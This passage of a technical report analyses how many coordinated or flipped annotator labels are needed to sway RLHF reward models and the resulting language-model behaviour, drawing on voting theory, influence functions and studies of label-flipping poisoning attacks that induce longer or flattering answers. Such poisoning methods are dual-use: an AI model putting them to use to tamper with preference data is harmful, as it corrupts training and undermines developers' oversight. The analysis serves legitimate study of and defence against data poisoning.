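At an even split that is 0.375. At 90–10 it is 0.049. The table adds the chance that B, the response the coalition wants, gets the majority label when coalition members take none, one or two of the five places:

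| Honest share preferring A | One annotator is decisive | B wins, no members | B wins, one member | B wins, two members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.375 | 50% | 69% | 88% |
| 70% | 0.265 | 16% | 35% | 66% |
| 90% | 0.049 | 1% | 5% | 27% |

A coalition with one member on each of a hundred panels would cast the deciding label on about 37 of them if honest opinion is split evenly, and on about 5 if it is split 90–10.

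Larger panels sharpen the contrast enormously. For any odd number of annotators n, the chance of being decisive equals its value at an even split multiplied by

(4p(1 − p)) raised to the power (n − 1)/2

For five annotators at 90–10, this factor is about one eighth. For 101 annotators it is less than one in 10²². At an even split, a given annotator among the 101 is still decisive about 8% of the time. The 90–10 case with 101 annotators is the exponentially small chance in Xia's table, and the protection it describes hardly exists with five annotators.

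### From agreement to a higher threshold

Holders of the second position conclude that if most comparisons have firm majorities, a coalition must supply a fixed share of n on those comparisons, and the √n threshold applies only to the few that are nearly even. A small group would then find it hard to capture a dataset made up mostly of comparisons with firm majorities, and a developer could concentrate on auditing the contested ones.

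The size of that remainder is hard to tell from published data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets that kept each annotator's labels. In MultiPref, which had four annotators on each of about 10,000 comparisons, annotators disagreed about which response was better in roughly 39% of cases, not counting those with only ties or slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, which had three to five annotators on each of 12,000 comparisons, the figure was 24%. Rates this high don't require many contested comparisons. If every comparison were a 90–10 consensus, four annotators would still fail to agree unanimously on 34% of them. Strong preferences in opposite directions are better evidence of real division, and they appeared in 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons.

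Much of the disagreement was about taste. Differences over length, for example, figured in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Many of the ties in such data would be useless to a group with a political aim. However, 20% of the MultiPref disagreements involved a choice between two refusals, and such a group might well care how a model declines a sensitive request.

The conclusion about thresholds also assumes that each comparison has many labels. Xia considers the asymptotic results best suited to settings with few alternatives and many voters, such as political elections. Preference datasets are closer to the opposite, with tens of thousands of comparisons and a handful of labels on each. At n = 5, the near-tie band extends about 22 percentage points either side of 50%, so a 70–30 comparison counts as contested, and an annotator there is decisive 70% as often as on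 an exact tie. Three coalition members on a panel of five decide the result regardless of the other two labels. With a single label per comparison, which Xiao and colleagues regard as the usual case, the annotator always decides the result, even if 90% of the wider population prefers the other response.

Under those conditions, the number of labels a coalition needs is proportional to the number of comparisons it wants to control, with no square-root scaling. Controlling a thousand separate five-person panels for certain takes 3,000 labels, and controlling two thousand takes 6,000. Agreement among the other annotators raises the number needed only if the coalition is willing to accept a lower chance of success on each panel.

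The position also assumes that the labels on each comparison affect only that comparison, as the ballots in one constituency decide only its own seat. But a reward model shares its parameters across prompts, so a coalition might lower the score of a firmly favoured response through labels on different prompts. It is far from obvious that agreement among labellers about arithmetic would protect the model's scores on political questions.

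## The case that the threshold does not describe reward models

Holders of the third position would drop the square root altogether, because labels are scattered over thousands of comparisons and the model uses the same parameters for different prompts. A few dozen people may also supply most of the labels. On this view, √n has no definite meaning until someone specifies what n counts.

### One label per comparison

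Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. Chatbot Arena uses it to rank AI models. In the data they cite, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, about 26,000 per model, so each score is based on many votes. In reward modelling, the model scores individual responses, and developers usually compare each response with one other, once. At that rate, 100,000 responses give only 50,000 comparisons, while estimating a separate score for each response from random comparisons would take on the order of a million.

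Public datasets mostly follow this pattern. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for datasets in which two kinds of annotator had judged the same items, and ruled out PRISM, a well-known human feedback dataset, because it assigns one participant to each conversation. *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly kept one of MultiPref's four labels per comparison to imitate typical data collection. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgements of every response, and one of the datasets it describes has a single annotator on most comparisons.

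Even if only one annotator labels a comparison, the reward model may well rank the two responses the other way. It computes both scores from features of the text, using weights fitted to every label in the dataset.

The reply is that the relevant votes now include labels on other responses. Those labels also affect the reward gap between any two given responses, so some number of honest labels still bears on that gap. For a simple reward model, that number can be calculated.

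### How far one label reaches

Suppose the reward is linear, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of D numbers that a language model computes from the prompt x and response y, and w is a list of D weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calls linearity a standard assumption in theoretical work on RLHF. The assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because extra features can capture much of the nonlinearity.

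For comparison i, write dᵢ for the features of the first response minus those of the second. Let zᵢ be 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ = σ(w · dᵢ) be the model's predicted chance of that choice. Setting the derivative of the logistic loss to zero gives

Σ zᵢ dᵢ = Σ pᵢ dᵢ

This is the matching condition from the Borda proof, with feature totals in place of win totals.

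Now suppose a coalition flips some labels, and list each flipped comparison so that its new winner comes first. The left side rises by the sum of dᵢ over the flipped comparisons. The weights must change until the right side has risen by the same amount. A small change Δw raises it by HΔw, where H is the curvature matrix of the loss:

H = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) dᵢ dᵢᵀ

Solving for Δw and applying it to a target pair of responses with feature difference t gives

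change in target gap ≈ tᵀ H⁻¹ × (sum of dᵢ over the flipped labels)

For one comparison with n evenly split labels and a single feature difference of 1, H equals n/4, so flipping k labels moves the gap by about 4k/n. The formula log(a/b) gives the same answer when k is small.

In an election, every ballot for A counts the same, but the effect of flipping a reward model's training label depends on the features of the comparison. Suppose a reward model has two features, friendliness and technical detail. Nine thousand labels cover pairs that differ only by one unit of friendliness, and another thousand cover pairs that differ only by one unit of detail. Honest annotators split evenly on both. The target is a new, unlabeled pair in which one response has one more unit of each feature. Flipping a friendliness label moves the reward gap between the target responses by 4/9,000, or about 0.0004.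 Flipping a detail label moves it by 0.004, nine times as much. Flipping a label for a comparison on some other feature, one the target pair doesn't differ in, might have no effect.

The formula belongs to a family of estimates called influence functions. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested them on reward models built from an eight-billion-parameter language model. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's published dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In a second test they flipped 4.17% to favour flattering ones. The influence estimates identified the flipped labels better than GPT-4o or several outlier detectors did. When the team applied the method to the original, unflipped data, human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong. So the formula is still informative when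 the reward is a deep network. However, the tests measured only how well it ranks labels by influence, and a threshold also depends on the size of the influence.

### Where the square root returns

A sceptic might stop here: if flips differ so much in effect, no single number of them can be a threshold. But chance variation in the honest labels reaches the target gap through the same equation. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the standard result that the fitted weights are approximately normal, with covariance H⁻¹. The target gap then has variance tᵀH⁻¹t. (This assumes that honest preferences follow the fitted model. If they don't, the expression changes, but for a fixed set of features the variance still falls in proportion to 1/n.)

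On a single comparison with m evenly split labels, the variance of the gap is 4/m. The effective number of labels for any target can therefore be defined as

n_eff = 4 / (tᵀ H⁻¹ t)

This number is how many evenly split labels on the target would estimate its gap as precisely as the actual labels do. In the example with two features, which has 10,000 labels, it is 900. The standard deviation of the gap is 0.067, and a coalition can shift the gap by that much by flipping 17 labels on detail or 150 on friendliness. If the target had those 900 labels, the same shift would take 15 flips, which is half the square root of 900.

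The same square root appears when the coalition's labels are scattered. Honest noise in the target gap is the sum of n small independent contributions, one per label, and each has a standard deviation of half that label's influence. The total is therefore

½ × √n × (root-mean-square influence of a label)

If a coalition flips labels of that average influence, all in the direction that helps it, it matches the noise after √n/2 flips (50 in the example), however many features there are. The features set the multiple, anywhere from 15 to 150 here, while the square root comes from the independence of honest labels. As long as the features stay fixed and bounded, even a coalition with unusually influential labels needs on the order of √n flips to match the noise, because each label's influence shrinks like 1/n and the noise only like 1/√n.

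The target still has to be a near tie. If honest annotators would have produced a gap of 0.4 against the coalition, the coalition would need about 90 flips on the target just to cancel that gap, and the number of flips needed grows in proportion to n_eff.

If each of a dataset's n comparisons has one label that is equally likely to go either way, the variance of the fitted gap, averaged over those comparisons, is 4D/n. A typical comparison's gap is therefore estimated as precisely as it would be from n/D direct labels, so n_eff is typically about n/D. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 4,096 features, which makes n/D about 39 for the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF, the full Anthropic dataset, and about 10 for Nvidia's 40,476. Flipping the only label on a typical HH-RLHF comparison would move its gap by about 0.10, roughly a third of the gap's standard deviation.

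These figures support part of the sceptics' case. The effective number of comparisons differs from one question to the next, and it can be thousands of times smaller than the dataset. If most comparisons involve some difference in length, the effective number for a pure difference in length can approach the full 160,800.

The threshold is more doubtful for deep networks. Min and colleagues trained about 42 million parameters on their 15,000 comparisons, and with more parameters than labels H has no inverse, so estimates need a penalty or some other approximation. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model's error goes to zero as labels accumulate, but their guaranteed rate is slower than the one for linear models and gets slower as the number of features grows. That rate only gives an upper limit on the error, but if real models learned that slowly, n_eff would grow more slowly than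 the dataset. If n_eff grew like √n, for illustration, the number of flips needed on the target itself would grow like the fourth root of n, and an organised group would need fewer labels than the election theorems suggest. A developer could test this by refitting the reward model on resampled labels and measuring how much a given gap varies.

### Different labels, the same reward model

Another objection is that flips are the wrong thing to count. The linear fit depends on the labels only through D feature totals, so two sets of labels with equal totals give the same reward model, even if one contains far more flips.

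Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, turn this into a theory of the fewest flips that can produce a chosen reward function. Their attacker is an annotator who can change labels but not prompts or responses. Let h be the list of honest probabilities that the first response wins, one for each comparison, and v a list that would lead to the attacker's chosen reward. M is the matrix whose columns are the feature differences dᵢ. The attacker looks for a change c that solves

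minimise the total size of c, subject to M c = M (v − h), with every entry of h + c between 0 and 1

The equation fixes all D feature totals at the values the attacker wants. The problem is a convex programme, so any local minimum is also the global one, and standard methods can solve it exactly.

The planned change v − h is a point in a space with one dimension per comparison, and only its projection onto a subspace of at most D dimensions affects the fitted reward. With 160,800 comparisons and 4,096 features, that subspace has at most about 2.5% of the dimensions. If q is the projected change, the smallest total change that produces the same fitted reward is at least the sum of the squares of q's entries divided by the size of the largest entry. Kusaka and colleagues also prove an upper bound by blending the projected change with the original plan, since the projection alone can push some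 probabilities below 0 or above 1. In their synthetic tests, the total size of q was about three or four times the lower bound, and savings appeared once comparisons outnumbered features by roughly five to one.

They then tried the method on real data, starting from an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer. They reduced the number of flips and trained three open models on each version of the labels. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to the labels without a separate reward model.

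| Dataset | Comparisons | Reduction in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | None |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8.2% to 13.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 20.0% to 30.4% |

The three models have between 3,072 and 5,120 features, more than the smallest dataset has training comparisons, so nothing there was redundant.

Part of the reduction in flips on HH-RLHF came from a weaker attack. For the smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, the original flips lengthened answers by 55%, while the reduced set lengthened them by only 27%. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the increases were 108% and 87%. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the features and the honest labels and can adjust probabilities continuously rather than flip whole labels, and that the developer reaches the exact minimum of the loss.

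These results are evidence against using the number of flips to measure influence, but much weaker evidence against square-root scaling. Even after a 30% cut, the attack on HH-RLHF flipped about 5,600 labels, about 14 times the square root of the dataset's size. It needed that many because it aimed at a large, fixed change in behaviour, which requires flipping a fixed share of the labels, whereas the shift needed to tip a near tie shrinks as data accumulates. Redundancy reduces the number of flips needed in both cases but doesn't change how that number grows with the dataset.

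Kusaka and colleagues also prove that, when features are fixed during training, adding more never reduces the minimum number of labels an attacker must change, and they suggest that models with more features are more robust. That holds for an attacker who wants to control the entire reward function and so has more totals to match. Extra features may instead help a coalition targeting one near tie, because fewer honest labels then affect any one gap. If the network can adapt its features during training, the D constraints can shrink to one in the worst case and the minimum number of changed labels can fall much further, though Kusaka and colleagues consider that bound too conservative to guide a defence.

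### What a single annotator can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that, in the worst case, one strategic annotator can ruin the outcome. If that can happen, a threshold that rises with the number of annotators seems irrelevant.

The proof is a small example, shown here with numbers. Eleven annotators judge responses that have three features, and each annotator's true reward is a weighted sum of those features. Ten care only about the first feature, with a weight of 0.1. The eleventh cares only about the second, with a weight of 1, so nobody cares about the third. Response A has almost 10 units of the first feature and nothing else. Response B has 0.1 units of the second and almost 10 of the third.

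If everyone is honest, A wins. It is worth about 1 to each of the ten and nothing to the eleventh, a total of 10. Suppose the eleventh annotator instead labels as though the third feature mattered, with a weight of 1. The example sets the feature values so that this raises B's reported total just above A's, and the method picks B. The true total falls from 10 to 0.1, all of which goes to the eleventh annotator.

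The result depends on several assumptions. The method under attack, Pessimistic Social Welfare, fits a separate reward function to each annotator and adds them up, so a strong preference outweighs a weak one. Ordinary reward fitting instead pools all the labels. The result also assumes that each annotator supplies unlimited labels, which removes sampling noise and leaves nothing that a square root could describe. The proof adds up the annotators' rewards, whereas the paper defines welfare as their average. The proportional loss is the same either way, but the average welfare at stake shrinks as annotators are added, because the example gives the honest ones weaker and weaker preferences.

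That faintness brings the example back to the second position. With a weight of 0.1, an honest annotator prefers a response with one more unit of the first feature only 52.5% of the time. On a single comparison this is a lead of 5% of the honest labels, and an eleventh annotator adds labels equal to 10% of them. One person wins because the other ten are nearly indifferent. Adding more annotators doesn't help in the proof, since it divides the same total weight among them and their lead shrinks as fast as the manipulator's share does. (The paper proposes a median-based rule as a remedy.)

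The proposition does show a problem that vote counts miss. The manipulator used a feature on which nobody had a view and never disagreed with the majority about the first feature. A developer who checked only whether honest annotators agreed about the first feature would have seen no sign of trouble.

### Labels are not people

The election theorems set the threshold as a number of voters who cast one ballot each, but annotators supply thousands of labels each. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the data behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. If 40 people supply equal shares of 100,000 labels that all bear on one evenly divided question, each gives 2,500. The square root of 100,000 is about 316, so by the coin-toss calculation a single annotator has about eight times as many labels as the coalition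 threshold requires and doesn't need a coalition.

But both that calculation and the Bradley-Terry model leave out the tendency of one person's labels to agree with each other. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, the two responses' true values and the annotator's personal bias determine the annotator's choice, and the model's probabilities follow only if that bias is drawn at random, independently for each comparison. Someone with settled political views brings much the same bias to every political comparison.

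Survey statisticians handle this with a correction called the design effect. If each person gives m answers and any two of them have correlation ρ, the effective number of answers is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the correction to annotators and note that nobody has directly measured the correlation in RLHF data. For 40 people with 2,500 labels each, it gives:

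| Correlation within a person | Effective number of labels | Added labels for an 84% chance | The same in annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 316 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 3,850 | 1,610 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 5,010 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 11,200 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 15,800 | 6.3 |

If leanings are completely stable, the threshold is √40, or about six people, because the honest margin then depends on which 40 people the developer happened to hire. Even a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the number of labels needed by five.

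We can't tell from published agreement rates which row of the table applies. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which could mean that each of them was somewhat erratic or that they differed in consistent ways. Those two explanations correspond to rows at opposite ends of the table.

Contributions are also unequal. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web, reports that five of its 56 contractors provided about half the data. Even if contributions were equal within each group, the data would be as concentrated as if about 18 people had contributed equally. On an evenly divided question with stable leanings, the honest margin would then have a standard deviation of about 23% of all labels, and one of the five changing sides would move it by 20% of all labels.

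Leanings can also extend across a whole workforce. Jha compared experts with ordinary crowdworkers on the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. A developer who recruits from one pool therefore gets labels that partly reflect that pool's shared opinions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, as a hypothesis, that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' judgements in the same direction. They distinguish such a shared shift, which survives averaging however many labels the developer collects, from correlation between annotators, which reduces the effective sample size. A shared shift can help a coalition or work against it, depending on its direction, while correlation adds noise.

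The square root still applies, but it is not very informative at this scale, because six people out of 40 is 15% of the workforce. The table also treats the 40 as a random draw from a divided population, but once a developer has hired them, their mix of views is fixed. If 23 lean one way and 17 the other, the majority leads by 15,000 labels, and one newcomer with 2,500 will not overturn that lead.

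Buying more labels from the same 40 people changes little. If their leanings were fully stable, ten times as many labels from each person would leave the threshold at about six people, so a coalition would still have to supply the same share of the data. That share falls only when the developer recruits more people. Thumbs-up buttons in a public chat product usually collect labels from many people. Millions of users may each click a few times, so the number of labels is close to the number of people.

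## Whether success means reversing an order, shifting a score or changing behaviour

Most of the thresholds so far count the labels needed to rank one response above another. A coalition might want only to narrow the reward gap between them. Or it might care only about what the language model writes, which depends on both the scores and how developers use them. These aims require different numbers of labels, and those numbers grow at different rates as the honest data grows. Some of the disagreement about the square root therefore comes from different assumptions about the coalition's aim.

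### Order and score on one comparison

Take one comparison with a free score for each response. If a share p of the labels favours A, the fitted reward gap is the log-odds of that share, log(p / (1 − p)). A small change in the share moves the gap by

1 / (p(1 − p))

times as much. This factor is 4 at an even split, 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%. With 1,000 labels, one flip moves the gap by 0.004 at an even split and by about 0.1 at 99%. The counts show why. At 990–10, one flip raises B's count by a tenth, but at 500–500 it raises it by only a five-hundredth.

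So a flip moves the score least at a near tie, where it is most likely to change the order. The table assumes 1,000 honest labels and a coalition that wants to help B. In the top row, "put B ahead" means an 84% chance that B ends up ahead.

| Honest share preferring A | Effect of one flip on the gap | Flips to put B ahead | Flips to lower the gap by 0.5 | Flips to match chance variation in the gap |
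|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.004 | 16 | 122 | 16 |
| 90% | 0.011 | 401 | 55 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 491 | 6 | 3 |

If the developer collects 100 times as many labels, putting B ahead takes ten times as many flips at an even split and about 100 times as many in the other rows, consistent with the second position. Lowering the gap by 0.5 takes 100 times as many flips in every row, so the number needed for that aim doesn't follow a square root even at an even split. Matching the chance variation takes √(np(1 − p)) flips, which rises only tenfold in every row, including the 99% consensus.

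The claim that √n labels are enough to matter and the claim that a coalition needs a fixed share of the data can therefore both be true of the same comparison. But matching the chance variation is a weak kind of success, because that variation shrinks as the data grows.

### How a shifted score can reverse a different order

A shift in one gap matters more when it changes what the reward model predicts about another pair. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, work through an example. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer A to C, 98% prefer B to C, and nobody compares A with B. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that 67% would prefer A to B. If the 99% becomes 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5%, and if it becomes 98.01%, the prediction falls to 50%. (The paper gives about 96% for the higher figure, but its own formula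 gives 99.5%.)

With 1,000 labels comparing A with C and another 1,000 comparing B with C, flipping 11 labels from A to C is enough to put B ahead of A, even though nearly everyone prefers both to C. Such lopsided labels carry little information about the exact size of a gap, so the 2,000 labels together give an estimate of the gap between A and B that is only as precise as one from 26 evenly split labels comparing them directly.

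Xu and Kankanhalli also used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They fixed the preference within one pair at 99%, varied it within a second pair in steps of five percentage points and left out the third pair. The model's stated preferences swung from near 0% to near 100% after comparatively small changes in the training data. Some swings occurred where the theory doesn't predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to optimisation difficulties. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that such jumps happen than that the formula predicts where they happen.

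### From scores to behaviour

Suppose the base model is equally likely to write A or B. Putting the log-odds into the formula for the trained model gives

new probability of A = p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β)

where β is the tilt strength. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent formula. The next step, which is this report's own calculation, is to differentiate it with respect to p:

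β × (p(1 − p))^(β − 1) / (p^β + (1 − p)^β)²

A value of 1 means that moving one percentage point of the labels moves the model's behaviour by one percentage point.

| Tilt strength β | Effect at p = 0.5 | Effect at p = 0.9 | Probability of writing A at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0009 | 99.998% |

At an even split the effect always equals β. As the split becomes more lopsided, the score becomes more sensitive to labels, but the model's behaviour becomes less sensitive to the score because the probability of A is already close to 0 or 1. At β = 1 these two changes cancel exactly, so a flipped label has the same effect at any split. When β is below 1, a flipped label has more effect when the comparison is lopsided.

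Near ties therefore have the most influence on behaviour only when β exceeds 1. The second position depends on this condition if it is a claim about what the language model writes and not just about which response scores higher.

The calculation also depends on the base model writing both responses about equally often. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that for a property a response either has or lacks, the change in how often the model's responses have it scales with a(1 − a), where a is how often the base model's responses had it. If the base model nearly always or nearly never does something, a modest reward gap changes little. Suppose the base model writes A 99 times as often as B. With β = 5, flips then have the most effect where only about 28% of annotators prefer A, because that is roughly where the annotators' preference for B offsets the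 base model's tendency to write A. A coalition that wants to change behaviour may therefore do best to target a comparison on which annotators clearly favour one response.

### When √n labels change behaviour

Return to a comparison on which honest labels are exactly tied and the base model is undecided. A coalition that flips √n/2 labels moves the reward gap by 2/√n, which is one standard deviation of its chance variation. Training multiplies that by β, so the log-odds of writing the coalition's response rise by 2β/√n. The model then writes that response with the following probability:

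| Honest labels | Flips | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 55% | 73% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50.5% | 52.5% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 50.05% | 50.25% | 51% |

Before the honest labels are known, the coalition in each row has the same 84% chance of getting its response ranked first. But with a million labels, ranking first hardly changes what the model writes. At a fixed β, changing behaviour by a fixed amount requires flipping a number of labels proportional to n, even on a perfect tie. The square-root threshold applies to behaviour only if β is at least comparable to √n. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a related result, that the reward scale needed to make choices nearly deterministic grows without limit as the options approach indifference.

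The relevant n is the effective number of labels, which can be small. For a typical comparison in HH-RLHF, it was about 39 under the linear model, and the square root of 39 is about 6. A tilt strength of 20 is well above 6, so behaviour on such a comparison would mostly follow the order. On a question that a million labels bear on directly, it would not, because the square root of a million is 1,000.

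### How hard current training pushes

Papers usually report the weight on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty for moving away from the base model, and the tilt strength β is one divided by that weight. Slocum and colleagues put the usual weight at 0.01 to 0.1, so β is usually 10 to 100. At β = 10, an 80–20 split among annotators becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the ideal solution. At a weight of 0.001, the ideal solution effectively contains a single response, according to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026).

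Actual training falls short of that. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured the shortfall in an experiment similar to what a coalition would attempt. They changed the labels on a few hundred extra pairs per feature so that a reward model scored responses higher or lower for headers, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources. Then they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against each version, in 54 runs.

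Their KL weight of 0.005 implies a β of about 93 in the log-odds units used here, but after 200 steps the model had responded to the changes as if β were only about 20. In longer runs, the early response was about the same at all three KL weights tested. Cutting the weight to a quarter should eventually have quadrupled the response, but it slightly less than doubled it, as though training itself imposed an extra penalty. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) likewise found in a small DPO experiment that the gain was about half of what the ideal tilt would give at the same KL divergence.

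A tilt strength of 20 is still far above 1. If that value is at all typical, flips near a tie have by far the most effect on behaviour when the base model gives the two responses roughly equal probability.

Wang and colleagues also tested how well scores predict behaviour. Before each run, they calculated how strongly each feature covaried with the change in reward across the current model's own responses. This predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent, and 82% of the size of the behavioural change in formatting and length. The measure is zero for anything the model always or never does, in line with the a(1 − a) result. When an edit lowered the reward for headers, which the model used heavily, the behavioural change eventually reached two to three times the forecast. A coalition trying to discourage a common habit might therefore achieve more than a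 forecast from the initial model suggests.

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two such projects, but both concern training in reasoning, and at least one used fixed rules instead of a reward model fitted to human choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without a penalty, the ideal solution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so behaviour depends only on the order of the scores.

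Repeated training can have a similar effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies runs that periodically reset the KL penalty's reference model to the latest model. If each round reaches its optimum, round i gives the same solution as a single round with the original KL weight divided by i, so ten rounds at β = 5 are equivalent to one at β = 50.

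A developer also has reasons to stop well short of this. In the experiments of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a large reward model stood in for human annotators and labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, on which the researchers trained smaller reward models. The gain in true reward grew roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. There is little to gain from letting K grow much beyond log M.

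If the rewards of a prompt's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, a tilt of β produces a divergence of (βs)²/2. Setting that equal to log M gives a β of about 4/s for 3,000 comparisons and 5/s for 300,000. This estimate omits a factor for how much of the data bears on each prompt. A hundredfold increase in data raises the useful tilt by a quarter, while √n rises tenfold. If the developer tunes β this way, a coalition of √n labels can still reverse a tied order after that increase, but its effect on behaviour falls to about an eighth.

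Developers can also limit the tilt by stopping training early. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for finishing a language model, optimised the raw reward-model score with a length penalty and released the checkpoint from iteration 29. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the early response hardly depended on the KL weight, so for a short run, the duration of training may indicate the real tilt better than the weight does.

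### Penalties and early stopping in the reward fit

The log-odds formula assumes that the reward model fits the label shares exactly, which developers often deliberately prevent. *RLBFF* (2025) trained its Bradley-Terry models for a single pass over Nvidia's dataset because such models tend to overfit after that. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues note in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) that DPO, which has no separate reward model to restrain it, can produce a model that always gives the same response.

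A penalty on large gaps removes most of the extra sensitivity on lopsided comparisons. If the developer adds 0.05 × g² to the average loss per label, where g is the gap, the sensitivity factors at 50%, 90% and 99% fall from 4, 11 and 101 to 2.9, 3.7 and 4.2. This makes it much harder to shift the score on a consensus comparison, but reversing the order takes as many flips as before because the penalty doesn't change the sign of the gap.

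Stopping training early has a similar effect. If both scores start out equal, the first steps of training move the gap between them in proportion to p − 1/2. A flip then shifts the gap by the same amount at every split. Because behaviour responds most to the gap when the model is undecided, a flip changes behaviour most near a tie, whatever the value of β. With an exact fit, this is true only if β exceeds 1. Even the mild penalty above relaxes that condition. At β = 1, a flip has an effect of 0.71 at an even split and 0.64 at 90–10.

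### Choosing the best of several samples

A developer can also use a reward model without further training the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this reweights each response by its rank among the base model's possible responses, raised to the power N − 1, so the size of a reward gap makes no difference.

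When two responses are equally likely to be sampled, the system returns the higher-scoring one unless all N samples are the other, which gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 1 − 1/2^N. For N = 4 this is 94%, whether the score gap is 3 or 0.0001. A coalition that reverses the order raises the probability of its response from 6% to 94%. On a tied comparison it can do this with about √n/2 flips, however large n is, so the square-root threshold applies fully to behaviour here. On a 90–10 comparison, narrowing the gap without closing it does not change how often the system returns each response.

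Real prompts have far more than two possible responses, and many have similar scores, so a shift too small to move a response past one rival may still move it past others. The selection rule can also make the size of the score gap matter again. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a version of best-of-n that picks among the samples at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. As the number of samples grows, its output approaches the tilted distribution, and the coalition again needs a number of flips proportional to n to change behaviour by a fixed amount.

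## What agreement in the data protects and what it leaves exposed

People who hold the second position expect a coalition to have little influence in a dataset where annotators mostly agree. The extent to which agreement on one question protects another depends on which features the two questions share.

### A million consensus comparisons

Suppose annotators split evenly over whether a chatbot should answer a disputed political question directly or give a balanced overview. The developer has 2,000 labels on comparisons between these two kinds of response and 1,000,000 on other comparisons, where honest annotators split 90–10.

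Suppose the million consensus comparisons are about arithmetic, with one right response and one wrong one. The two political answers don't differ in arithmetic, so no arithmetic label affects the gap between them. The effective number of labels on the political question is therefore 2,000, and the honest margin has a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45. A coalition that adds 45 labels has an 84% chance of putting its preferred answer ahead. Those labels are 0.0045% of the data, and far fewer than the roughly 1,000 you would get by taking the square root of the whole dataset's size. Agreement about arithmetic would not protect the political question even if the data had ten million more arithmetic labels.

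Suppose the million comparisons are now about everyday advice, where 90% of annotators prefer the more direct answer, and the reward model has a single feature for directness. The political and everyday labels then determine the same weight. The more direct response wins 901,000 of the 1,002,000 labels, so the fitted gap is log(901,000/101,000), or 2.19, for any pair that differs by one unit of directness, including the political one. A coalition that favours the overview would have to flip about 400,000 labels, or 40% of the data, to erase the more direct response's lead of 800,000. That share stays the same as the dataset grows.

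This lead outweighs honest annotators' labels just as strongly. Even if all 2,000 political labels favoured the overview, the direct answer would still score 2.18 higher. A coalition that favours direct political answers already gets the result it wants without supplying any labels.

Real reward models have thousands of features, which puts them somewhere between these cases. Agreement protects a contested question only to the extent that the model's features don't distinguish it from the questions people agree on. Suppose the model also has a feature for directness on political questions, which is zero in all everyday comparisons. Only the 2,000 political labels affect this feature's weight, and the fit sets it to about −2.2, which cancels the general weight on directness. The political gap returns to zero and the threshold returns to 45 added labels, even though the political comparisons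 still share the general feature with a million others.

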